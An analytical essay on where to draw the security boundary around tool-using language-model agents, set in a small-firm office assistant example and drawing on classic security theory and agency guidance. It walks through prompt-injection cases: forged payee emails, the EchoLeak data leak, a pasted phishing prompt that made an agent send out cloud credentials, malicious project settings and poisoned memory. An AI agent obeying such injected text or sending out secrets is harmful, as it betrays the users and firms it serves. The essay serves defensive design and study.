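# Where the System Boundary of a Tool-Using Language Model Agent Lies

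## The parts of an agent and the security ideas used to bound it

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result each time, until it stops. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and applies the rules its developer wrote. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on more than the model, including the documents it reads, the accounts it can use and any other agents it hands work to. Anyone who secures an agent, tests it or answers for its conduct has to decide which of these to count as part of the system. The system boundary separates the components that an analysis or safeguard covers from everything it treats as outside.

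An agent might work as an office assistant at a small firm. It reads one employee's mail and the firm's shared files, sends mail in her name and pays invoices. It delegates web research to a subagent, another agent that does part of a task and reports back.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the employee types a request to pay the caterer's invoice if it matches the quote. The harness first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step, and the employee's sentence is a small part of it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the context of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. General instructions and tool definitions come near the top, followed by a description of the agent's permissions, any standing instructions that the developer or user keeps in files, a note on the working environment and, last, the user's message. Each item has a role (system, developer,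 user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have.

A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model calls it. The office assistant has tools for searching the mailbox, opening a file, sending a message, paying an invoice and starting the subagent. The model uses the context to produce either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and arguments. Here it produces a call to search for the caterer's invoice. The model has no connection to the mail server, so the harness runs the search and appends the result to the context. The harness then sends the whole context back to the model, which may next produce a call to open the quote in the shared folder, and after that a call to pay the invoice. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call in it. Anthropic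 calls each pass through this loop a turn in the documentation for its agent-building kit, and counts four turns in a worked example where the agent repairs failing software tests. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer.

Codex resends the entire conversation with every call to the model. A message that such an agent reads in its first turn is therefore still in the context when the model writes a payment request in the fifth. When the context nears the model's limit, however, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. If an employee typed "ask me before paying more than 500 euros" in the morning, that rule could be gone from the context by the afternoon, although nobody had withdrawn it. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the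 harness adds to every request.

Rules that the harness enforces outside the context do not fade in this way. Anthropic's harness checks tool calls against the developer's permission rules before running them, and developers can add their own functions, which run outside the model's context, to intercept calls. When a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

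### Memory, credentials and subagents

Some harnesses keep a memory by saving notes from one session and adding them to the context they build for later ones, so a sentence the assistant noted in March can affect a payment in June. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and the risks at each, warns that malicious data stored in memory can lead to persistent attacks.

The harness uses credentials, such as the tokens that the mail server and the bank accept, when it runs a tool, and the model never needs to see them. Whether the agent's code can reach them depends on how the developer arranges the software. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a common design in which the harness and its credentials share one container, a packaged software environment, with the files and code that the agent runs. Anthropic's hosted service instead runs the harness outside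 the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes the company's reasoning that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected path. This reasoning covers theft of a credential but not misuse through the proper tool, since an assistant that cannot read the bank's token can still ask the harness to pay the wrong account.

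The assistant's model starts a subagent by writing an ordinary tool call, and the harness runs another loop with its own context. According to Anthropic's guide to subagents, that conversation normally starts fresh, and only its final message returns to the parent. The research subagent might read twenty web pages about the caterer and send back three sentences. The assistant's context stays short because the pages are not added to it.

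### Prompt injection

Mail, files, notes and reports all reach the model as text in the same context as the employee's request. Prompt injection exploits this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines it as the model obeying as an instruction data that it was only meant to read. An email might contain a sentence, written for any software that processes it, saying that the caterer's payments now go to another account. If the assistant pays that account, the injection has worked. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes the model's input, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document that the agent later retrieves.

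The definition is harder to apply than it looks, however, because agents are supposed to take some instructions from what they read. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of tool documentation, which is meant to change an agent's behaviour. In another of their examples, an agent told to summarise one entry in a list of software problems finds that the entry depends on another and summarises both. They distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. A quote that refers to a revised price list gives the office assistant a good reason to open the price list, but not to change the payee.

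### Reach, authority and influence

"Boundary" can mean three lines around an agent: what its code can reach, what it has authority to do, and what can influence its decisions. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) separates reach from authority. Its monitor, also called Kairos, sits at the edge of the agent's isolated environment. In the paper's terms, confinement ensures that the agent's effects leave that environment only through the monitor, and authorisation decides which effects the monitor releases. Both are needed because an agent following an injected instruction can do harm without breaking out of its environment. It acts as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is induced to act for someone who lacks that authority.

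In the office example, the three lines fall in different places. The assistant can write short scripts, such as one to add up a spreadsheet. These run in a sandbox that contains the shared folder and has no network connection. The mail and payment tools run in the harness, outside the sandbox. The firm's policy puts the payroll file off limits, even though it is in the shared folder.

| Item | Can the assistant's code reach it? | Has the assistant authority over it? | Can it influence the assistant? |
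|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll file in the shared folder | Yes | No | Only if a script or tool opens it |
| The firm's bank account | No | Yes, through the payment tool | Barely |
| An email from a stranger | No; the mail tool fetches it | It may read and answer it | Yes |
| A web page that the subagent reads | No | No | Yes, through the subagent's report |

The agent can reach the payroll file without having authority over it, and it has authority over the bank account, which is outside its reach. The web page is outside both its reach and its authority. The page's author has no account at the firm and can't run anything on its computers, but a sentence from the page may still pass through the subagent's report and influence a decision about money. A security review that covered only the sandbox would include the scripts but miss the payment.

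Commercial agents also sandbox only some of their parts. Codex places a message in the context that describes its sandbox, but Bolin notes that this sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, Anthropic runs shell commands and the model's code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent's loop runs directly on the user's device. Reading and writing files in connected folders and fetching from the web also happen there, under a separate system of permissions.

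The model often runs on a provider's servers rather than the user's machine, so the harness sends the context over the network at every turn. Hempel and colleagues count this connection as internal to the agent and assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker. That assumption is reasonable for most firms, but it places a separate company, reached over the internet, inside the boundary.

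### Confinement, the reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Computer scientists worked out most of the vocabulary for these questions between 1972 and 1985, for machines that many people shared. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on his own data. If the service does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence, but if it passes his data to the service's owner, there will generally be no sign. The confinement problem is how to constrain a running program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

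Lampson lists ways in which a service could leak, from writing a file in its owner's directory to varying its load on the machine in a pattern that another program can observe. He sorts them into storage; legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service; and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. He argues that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. Forbidding it to call other programs as well would prevent leaks, but he considers that rule quite impractical. His workable version lets a confined program call another if the customer trusts that program or confines it too.

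The office assistant fails nearly all of these conditions. It keeps notes between sessions, and it calls a subagent that reads the open web, so confining the assistant requires confining the subagent too. Outgoing mail is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, and he requires the caller to determine everything the program puts into such a channel. But an employee who had to dictate every message in full would have little use for an assistant. An agent whose job is to communicate therefore cannot be confined in the strict sense of 1973. Hempel and colleagues use the word in a weaker sense, in which effects may leave if they pass the monitor.

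The idea of such a monitor comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that one of those people was malicious and could run their own programs. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of the types of reference the user is authorized to make. The panel pictured the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

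Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this. It must be tamperproof, since otherwise its decisions can't be trusted. The system must always invoke it; if some programs bypass the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. And it must be small enough that its builders can be sure they have analysed and tested it completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. The report applies these requirements to the HIS 635, a mainframe of the day. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it handled input and output for the user, which violated the second requirement. The operating system itself, if counted as the mechanism, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

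A rule in the harness that inspects each payment is a small reference monitor. The requirement it tends to have trouble meeting is constant invocation, because the rule works only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. Hempel and colleagues argue that defences that monitor an agent's declared tools have this problem, since they don't cover a script that the agent writes and runs. The level of the check also matters. For agents that work by clicking and typing on a screen, Christodorescu and colleagues observe that policies about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, while policies at too high a level may have nothing concrete to enforce them. For example, "Pay no new payee without approval" is easy to check in a payment tool that receives a name and an amount, but nearly impossible to check in a stream of mouse movements.

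The US Department of Defense (1985), in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, calls the parts on which such checking depends the trusted computing base. The base consists of all the hardware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. Some writers call its boundary the security perimeter. Designers must build the base so that protection doesn't depend on anything outside it being trustworthy, and the Department adds that confidence falls as the amount of code inside grows. The perimeter encloses the protection mechanisms, so in a well-built system the office assistant would be outside it. The base may also include more than the component that judges tool calls. *AGATE* (2026), a proposal for defending agents while they run, also counts the host's mechanisms for intercepting those calls, delivering genuine approvals and protecting the policy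 from changes.

### Why the model cannot hold the last check

Developers can train a model to refuse suspicious payments, and a model that usually refuses is useful, but it is a bad reference monitor by Anderson's requirements. An attacker can tamper with it by sending an email, because his text enters the same context as the model's instructions. The model also does not check every operation, since a script's individual operations do not pass through it once the script is running. And no one can analyse the model completely. Christodorescu and colleagues state that we cannot prove a language model will always enforce a policy, and they compare this to hardware memory protection that works only with some probability. If a monitor denies 99% of improper requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it allows. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed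 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

Good test results do not prove that a system is secure. Anderson argued that when the "tiger teams" of his day tried to break into a system and found no way in, its security was still unknown. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit for its coding agent's automatic approval of actions, writing that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate".

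Some failures would persist even if models were much better at spotting suspicious text. The trade publication InfoQ (2026) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which a phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a plausible instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside destination. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A warier model might have refused more often, but the request came from the agent's legitimate user, and the context may contain little to distinguish a deceived employee from one with a good reason. A block on outgoing connections does not depend on that distinction. For a similar reason, *AGATE* gives no weight to a model's own statement that an action is safe or that someone approved it.

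Researchers nonetheless disagree about whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) leaves it out and requires its outputs to pass deterministic checks before they can have any effect. Dehghantanha calls the model an "untrusted code generator" but includes its weights in the base. These positions are closer than they sound because, by the Department of Defense's definition, a component belongs to the base if the protection depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. If the model's training is the firm's only protection against losing money to a forged email, the model is already in the base, and the designer's task is to remove that dependence.

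Rules written in advance cannot anticipate every legitimate action, so keeping language models out of authorisation entirely makes an agent less useful. Kairos allows effects that its operator's policy clearly permits, refuses some others outright and by default refers doubtful ones to a second language model, which can decide nothing else. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, this cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, about as many as with no defence. A strict version that refused every doubtful effect completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks and was not measurably better at stopping attacks. A model can therefore usefully judge unclear cases, as long as its errors cannot override the fixed rules. Accordingly, Hempel and colleagues guarantee confinement even against a fully hostile agent, provided the monitor and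 host are sound, but offer only measurements for authorisation.

### Four ways of enforcing a boundary

Designers limit an agent in four main ways. Sandboxing runs the agent's code in an isolated environment that restricts which files, processes and networks the code can reach. Capability scoping ties each tool or credential to particular resources and operations. It uses tokens of the kind that *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines as an "unforgeable ticket" to a named object. Least privilege, in the Department of Defense's wording, grants each user or program "the most restrictive set of privileges" needed for its authorised tasks. Information-flow control labels data by its source or sensitivity and checks the labels wherever the data could affect an action or leave the system.

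## Where threat models and standards draw the line

Before a firm can use any of these four methods, someone has to decide which parts of the agent the method should cover. Published definitions disagree about this, even about whether to include the model. In a standard textbook definition, the model is almost the whole agent, while Microsoft tells developers to treat it as an outside service. Much of the disagreement arises because the definitions serve different purposes. A definition that helps a researcher state a learning problem may be of little use to an owner who has to approve an agent, or to an engineer who has to decide which inputs to check.

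### The limit of the agent's control

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto divide the world into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step t, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new state. A single function describes how the environment behaves:

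p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{Sₜ = s′, Rₜ = r | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ₋₁ = a}

This is the probability of each next state s′ and reward r after the agent takes action a in state s.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The boundary between agent and environment marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of the environment, even though they are inside the robot's body. The computation of rewards is also part of the environment, because the rewards define the agent's task.

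For the office assistant, the context serves as the state and a tool call as the action. The model determines the wording of a payment request, but not whether the harness carries it out, what the bank does with it or what a mail search returns, so the harness, the tools, their results and the bank all belong to the environment. The subagent is also part of the environment. Sutton and Barto allow for several agents working at once, with one agent's decisions forming part of the state that another faces, as the task the assistant writes does for its subagent. Memory is harder to place. Notes that the assistant can rewrite at will would count as part of the agent, but not if the harness trims them or anyone else, such as an employee, can edit them.

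"Control" here means control by the agent, whereas a security reviewer usually asks what the firm controls. The model cannot rewrite the harness, so the harness is outside the agent and can restrain the model. If the assistant had permission to edit the file that holds its payment rules, those rules would be part of the agent and would no longer restrain it. The definition helps less in tracing a bad payment to its cause, because a forged email and the firm's own payment tool are both classed as environment.

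Sutton and Barto leave open where to draw the line. In an exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, the torque of the tyres or choices of where to go. Someone testing the office assistant has a similar choice. Suppose the assistant asks to pay a forger and the harness blocks the request. The assistant fails if the action is writing a payment request, but passes if the action is moving money, because the test then includes the harness.

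### What one official approves

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the boundary for a different purpose, so that a named person can accept the risk of running the system. NIST's glossary defines the *system boundary*, also called the authorization boundary, as all the components that an authorizing official is to approve for operation, excluding connected systems that have their own approval. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which federal agencies must follow, one organisation generally has budgetary, programmatic or operational authority over the components, which include people and processes as well as technology. The boundary excludes "enabling systems", which provide services such as log-in or monitoring, and other systems that merely interact with the approved one.

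NIST notes that executives outside government can use the same idea, so the owner of the small firm could take the official's role. Her boundary would include the harness, the firm's own tools, the assistant's memory, the shared folder and a subagent that the same harness runs. It would also include the employee who types the requests and the procedure for approving a new payee. The bank and the mail provider would be outside. The model could be inside or outside, because NIST lets organisations set the boundary and recognises that some or even all of a system may be beyond the direct control of the organisation that authorises it.

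An owner remains responsible for using a service even when it lies outside the boundary she approves. NIST holds the official accountable for the use of external providers' services and requires organisations to consider the risks that connections introduce. NIST keeps this arrangement in its newer guide to system plans, which cover both the assets within an authorization boundary and the systems connected to it.

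An organisation can also divide a system into subsystems with their own internal boundaries. The whole system then takes the highest impact rating of any part, so an assistant that can pay invoices would take the payment tool's rating even if its research subagent rated low. NIST warns that protections chosen separately for each subsystem may be too weak for the whole system, and tells organisations to examine the interfaces, which in the office means the subagent's report. NIST developed this framework for information systems in general, but is now preparing sets of security controls for AI, with single-agent and multi-agent systems as separate use cases.

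### What an analyst should examine

Google draws a wider boundary, and its map of an agent has four parts. The application collects the user's instructions and background data. The reasoning core consists of one or more models. Orchestration covers memory, tools, retrieved content and any auxiliary models, such as safety classifiers. Response rendering turns the agent's output into something a user can see. Google calls the orchestration parts "external components" but includes them in the map, and it defines tools as the external interfaces and services through which an agent acts. The office assistant's map therefore includes the bank's payment service, although the firm's owner could not approve or alter it. Google includes rendering because displaying an unsanitized reply can leak data or run malicious code in the employee's browser.

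Google also marks who can reduce each risk. It names both those who create models and those who build on them for leaks of sensitive data, but only those who build on them for harmful actions that an agent takes by mistake or because an attacker manipulated it. Under the map, the firm and its software supplier are thus responsible for preventing a bad payment, even when the cause is a service that neither of them runs. The map's controls for this are user approval, limited permissions and logging, all of which work on the agent's side of the connection.

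The widest definition is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. The agencies include the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows in an agentic system, and say that some systems can create subagents. They later add humans, guardrails, datasets and hardware. They say that analysing components one at a time is not enough, because security risks often emerge from interactions between them.

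One of their scenarios is close to the office assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments with the agent's authority. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. A reviewer who ranked each component's risk separately would probably have looked at that tool last.

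The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about third-party components, including malicious tools with names similar to those of legitimate ones, insecure configuration, and tools that load new packages while running. They recommend verifying where each component comes from, keeping a registry, and restricting the agent to a regularly rechecked list of approved tools and versions. They also want owners to incorporate only components that the owners fully understand, including any external effects. Taken literally, this would exclude the language model, which nobody fully understands. More generally, they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval before high-impact actions, but an office assistant that pays invoices by itself would have trouble meeting either condition.

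The agencies' concern about accountability is mostly about evidence. When planning, retrieval and execution agents all contribute to a wrong payment and each keeps only a partial log, it is hard to establish which component or design choice caused the error. Tools may also act outside what the agencies call the system's "monitoring boundary", so a component can belong to the system by definition but be missing from its records. The agencies recommend unified logs of exchanges between agents, and policies that define legal accountability and say who owns each risk. They do not say how an organisation should divide that accountability with its tool suppliers and model provider.

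### What an engineer should trust

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft names four in its advice for Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents. They separate the application from the model's service, the storage for past conversations, the services that supply extra context, and the services that tools call. This places the model across a trust boundary from the application. Microsoft tells developers to treat the arguments a model writes for a tool as untrusted, much like user input to a website.

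Microsoft also assigns a trust level to each role in the context. It gives the highest trust only to system messages and treats user messages, the model's own messages and tool results as untrusted. This makes sense for a public website, where any user could be an attacker. In the office, it puts the employee's request on the same level as a stranger's email, although the assistant acts on her authority and not the stranger's, so the firm would need a finer distinction than Microsoft's table offers. Microsoft's advice on saved conversations applies more easily to the office. Restoring one from an untrusted source is the same as accepting untrusted input, because someone who tampered with the storage could relabel an ordinary message as a system message.

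Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a pipeline that contains an optional planner, the model, tools, memory, a retriever for stored documents and messages between agents. Their trusted computing base contains the model's weights, the system prompt, the software that isolates and limits tools, the storage for secrets, and the stores and indexes of an organisation's own documents. It excludes user inputs, external content and tool outputs. One of their five classes of adversary is a compromised outside service, but they leave compromise of the companies that provide closed models out of scope. Unlike Microsoft, they therefore place the model on the trusted side of the line, but they and Microsoft all want software to check its output before anything acts on it.

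The treatment of stored documents is harder to apply. A caterer's quote arrives as external content, but the employee then saves it in the shared folder, which is one of the firm's own stores. Dehghantanha and Homayoun contrast hostile content with collections that someone has vetted, and an employee can save an attachment without vetting it. If the folder holds both the firm's policies and its suppliers' attachments, the assistant cannot decide whether to believe a file just from knowing that the folder is inside the boundary.

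Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose a measure of risk that depends directly on where the analyst draws these lines. The analyst draws a graph in which each node is a stage of the pipeline and each arrow shows an influence that the design allows. If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, the "privilege escalation distance" is

PED = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π

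This measure is the smallest number of arrows between an untrusted input and a privileged action. A larger number indicates more barriers. In the office, a stranger's email is two arrows from a payment, through the assistant. A web page is three arrows away, through the subagent and then the assistant. An analyst who counted the subagent as trusted and left its web pages off the graph would find no path from the web to the bank. The measure gives every arrow the same weight by default, so three weak checks score better than two strong ones.

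### Six answers for one assistant

The table applies the definitions to the office assistant. For Sutton and Barto, "in" means part of the agent; for NIST, part of what the owner approves; for Google and the six agencies, something to examine; and for Microsoft and for Dehghantanha and Homayoun, something to trust. A dash marks a part that the source does not place inside or outside the boundary.

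| Part | Sutton and Barto | NIST | Google | Microsoft | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | In | Depends on who runs it | In | Out | In | In |
| Harness | Out | In | In | In | In | In |
| Tool code | Out | In if the firm runs it | In | In | Only what enforces limits | In |
| Tool results | Out | In once the firm stores them | In | Out | Out | In, as data sources |
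| Memory | Depends on who can edit it | In | In | Out | – | In |
| Subagents | Out | In if the firm runs them | – | – | – | In |
| Outside services | Out | Out, but the owner answers for using them | In | Out | Out | In |

The positions in the row for tool results are mostly compatible. Google and the six agencies place the caterer's email inside the boundary because an analyst should examine it, while Microsoft, Dehghantanha and Homayoun place it outside because the software should not trust it. A firm can do both. NIST's position is the easiest to misread. Once the firm stores the email, it is part of the information that the owner has agreed to protect, but her approval of the system does not cover whether the email is genuine.

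A more practical difference appears when a service changes after approval. Suppose that in March the owner approves an outside service that reads invoices and returns the payee, the amount and the account number. In June the company that runs the service replaces its software, but nothing in the office changes. In Sutton and Barto's terms, the agent is the same but the function p is different, so a test from March measured the assistant in an environment that no longer exists.

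Under NIST's framework, a supply-chain change that affects security can be a reason to reauthorise a system, but this helps only if the owner learns of the change. NIST acknowledges that when an external service changes rapidly, ordinary checks such as testing before deployment may not be feasible. If the organisation then doesn't trust the provider enough, it can add its own safeguards, accept more risk, find a better provider or do without the service. The six agencies' list of approved versions works well for software that the firm installs, but less well for a remote service, whose operator can change its behaviour without changing the version number. The agencies add that a permission granted at start-up can become outdated, and they want software to check it again at each request.

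Microsoft's approach works best for the June change, because code that checks every result does not depend on what anyone approved in March. But such code can recognise only some errors. An account number with the right number of digits passes a format check even if it isn't the caterer's. To catch the wrong account, the harness would need to check it against a separate record, such as a list of payees that the invoice service cannot edit.

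### Objections to wide and narrow boundaries

Critics of a wide boundary can argue that nobody could enforce it. The research subagent may read any page on the web, so anyone who writes a page, or whose writing is copied into one, may influence the assistant. The firm cannot inspect or manage all these people's work. NIST makes a milder version of this point when it warns that an authorization boundary with too many elements makes risk management unnecessarily complex.

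The reply is that a firm can control an influence without controlling its source. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend security controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system. The office assistant has few such points: the employee's requests, the mail tool, the shared folder, the outside invoice service and the subagent's report. A reviewer can list these without listing any web pages. The reply is convincing as long as the agent cannot open new channels. It works for the office assistant largely because the assistant's scripts run without a network connection, and it would be much weaker for an agent that can freely install packages from the internet.

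A narrow boundary, by contrast, can leave out both the cause of a failure and the harm. When a forged email leads to a payment, every component the firm owns may have worked as its developers intended. The mail tool fetched the mail, the model produced a well-formed request, and the harness checked that the assistant had permission to pay. The forger and the emptied bank account are outside the boundary. NIST warns against boundaries that are too limited, but the reason it gives is the cost of managing many small systems separately, not the causes that such boundaries miss.

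NIST's better defence is its rule that organisations must consider the risks of connections. An owner who approves only what she manages still has to ask what could come in through the mail tool. The rule has a gap, however, because NIST expects accountability for an outside system to rest within that system's own boundary. That works for the bank and for a cloud service that has been through its own approval, but a stranger's web page has no authorizing official. If the page causes a bad payment, the only person in NIST's scheme who can answer for it is the owner who connected the assistant to the web.

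Both objections are strongest against a firm that uses one line for everything. The owner of the office assistant can approve and enforce rules on the short list of parts she manages, while analyzing influences well beyond that list to find out which rules she needs. For example, her harness includes the rule "Pay no new payee without approval" because of an email that she could never have controlled.

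## Retrieved text, memory and settings that steer the agent

An email like that one usually reaches the model through retrieval, in which the harness searches a collection of text and adds the best matches to the context. Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to pay the caterer, and the model needs an account number. It writes a query such as "caterer bank details", and a search program compares the query with the messages and files in its index. Some programs count the words that the query and a passage share. Others use embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For a query with embedding q and a passage with embedding d, a common score is

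score(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

This score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, pictured as arrows, and it is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The harness copies the few highest-scoring passages into the context, which the model then uses to produce its next tool call.

The retrieval score measures how closely a passage resembles the query. It doesn't depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true, so a stranger's email about new bank details may score higher than the signed contract. If the model copies the account number from that email into a payment, the firm loses money even though the email contained no instruction. Anyone who writes a document that the search returns can influence the agent's next action just by stating something false.

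The model also has no reliable way to separate instructions in retrieved text from the instructions it should follow. A website can send commands to its database through one channel and customers' data through another, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of text. The harness marks each item with a role, but the marks are part of that sequence too, and their effect depends on training.

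### Mail and web pages

Anyone can send an email or publish a web page, so these are the easiest places for an outsider to put text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection and name emails, documents and code repositories among the outside sources that expose agents to it. Staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so companies that build agents evidently accept that the exposure exists.

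The best-known case in a deployed product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security research group Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's mail, files and chats. When an employee asked a question, retrieval could bring an outsider's email into the same context as internal documents. Text in the email could then make Copilot include internal data in its reply, formatted so that displaying the reply sent the data to the outsider's server. The employee did not have to click anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

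The outsider could not log in to the organisation or run code there, but Copilot could read the documents because the employee could, and the outsider exploited that access. A review limited to accounts and machines would have found little wrong, since the email was in a mailbox and Copilot stayed within the employee's permissions. Such a review might not have checked whether a stranger's text could share a context with confidential files, or whether the software made the reply safe before displaying it, and the leak depended on both failures.

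### Trusted tools and their descriptions

Checking a tool's version, signature and source code helps protect against a malicious tool, but not against hostile text in the results of a legitimate one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector may pass every malware check and still load a project's introductory file that someone has filled with instructions. Anthropic recommends scanning the results of any tool that uses the network as rigorously as web pages. In its own coding and desktop agents, a small, fast classifier can inspect a result before it enters the context. This slows the agent down, but the company prefers it to checking afterwards, because a successful attack appears in the log only as an authorised call that worked.

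Tool descriptions also enter the context, since the model needs them to choose a tool. The tool's supplier usually writes them. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which altered descriptions led agents to call malicious tools. A description can also have more opportunities than an email to influence the agent, because many harnesses include it in every request, even for unrelated tasks. A firm that reads a tool's code before installing it should read the description just as carefully, and again after an update.

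### Settings that ran before consent

Some text steers the harness without passing through the model. Coding agents read settings from the folder they work in, so that a team can share rules and commands along with its code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, and three of them involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review a proposed change, and the project's settings include a command for the harness to run automatically. Claude Code read those settings at startup, before asking the developer whether to trust the folder, so the command ran before she could refuse.

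A better-trained model could not have prevented this, because the harness ran the command by itself. The trust prompt came too late. Anderson found a similar problem in the HIS 635, which suspended its checks during input and output. Anthropic fixed all three vulnerabilities by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running a project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same machine like requests from the internet.

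Even when the harness asks at the right time, the question is hard for the developer to answer. Her one answer covers the whole folder, and she often has to give it before reading the files. Unless the harness asks again when the settings change, her answer also covers text written later.

### A prompt that the user pasted

In a controlled phishing exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a colleague's request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt described a routine task, but its setup steps included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending the contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs, which shows how reliably that prompt worked on the agent but not how many employees such an email would deceive.

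Trusting whatever the user types means assuming that she wants the result. This is reasonable when she wrote the request or read it closely. In the exercise, the attacker chose the words and the employee only pasted them, but they reached the harness in the user role, from her session and with her permissions. Defences in the model compare the agent's actions with the user's request, and here the two matched. Anthropic concludes that a classifier had no anomaly to catch, and adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

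The harness could mark pasted text as less trustworthy than typed text, but people constantly paste their own notes and genuine requests from colleagues. It could also ask the employee to confirm before it sends the file, which would help if the request showed the file and destination and the employee asked why a routine task needed either. Anthropic relies instead on blocking the outgoing connection and preventing the agent from accessing the credentials file.

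The same prompt could also have become retrieved text. Anthropic's staff posted it on Slack, the company's internal chat service, to discuss the exercise, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a distinctive string of characters to the conversation so that staff would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Memory that returns in later sessions

The persistent attacks Google warns of can start from several kinds of stored text. Anthropic lists a product's memory feature, standing instruction files, connected folders and the saved state of scheduled agents.

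Xu and colleagues study memory control-flow attacks, in which a stored instruction changes which tools an agent uses in a later, harmless task, or the order in which it uses them. They describe an agent with memory as

A = ⟨F, T, M, Φ_ret, Φ_upd⟩

where F chooses actions, T is the set of tools, M is the memory, Φ_ret retrieves the entries relevant to a task and Φ_upd writes new ones. The attacker cannot edit the memory, the tools or the system prompt, and can only interact with the agent in ordinary ways and rely on Φ_upd to store the instruction. Xu and colleagues trust the system prompt, the tools' code and the environment they run in, but not user input, outside content or the text in tool results.

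The tests covered GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 36 tools from each of two agent-building kits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Each tool had a safe and a risky version. In the main tests, the harness cleared the conversation before the later task, so only memory could carry the instruction over. With one malicious entry in memory, agents chose the risky version in 97.2% to 100% of trials and broke a required order of steps, such as an audit before a transfer, in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. Neither failure occurred in any trial with an empty memory or harmless entries. After the user typed a correction, the agents went back to the risky tool as soon as a later task retrieved the malicious entry.

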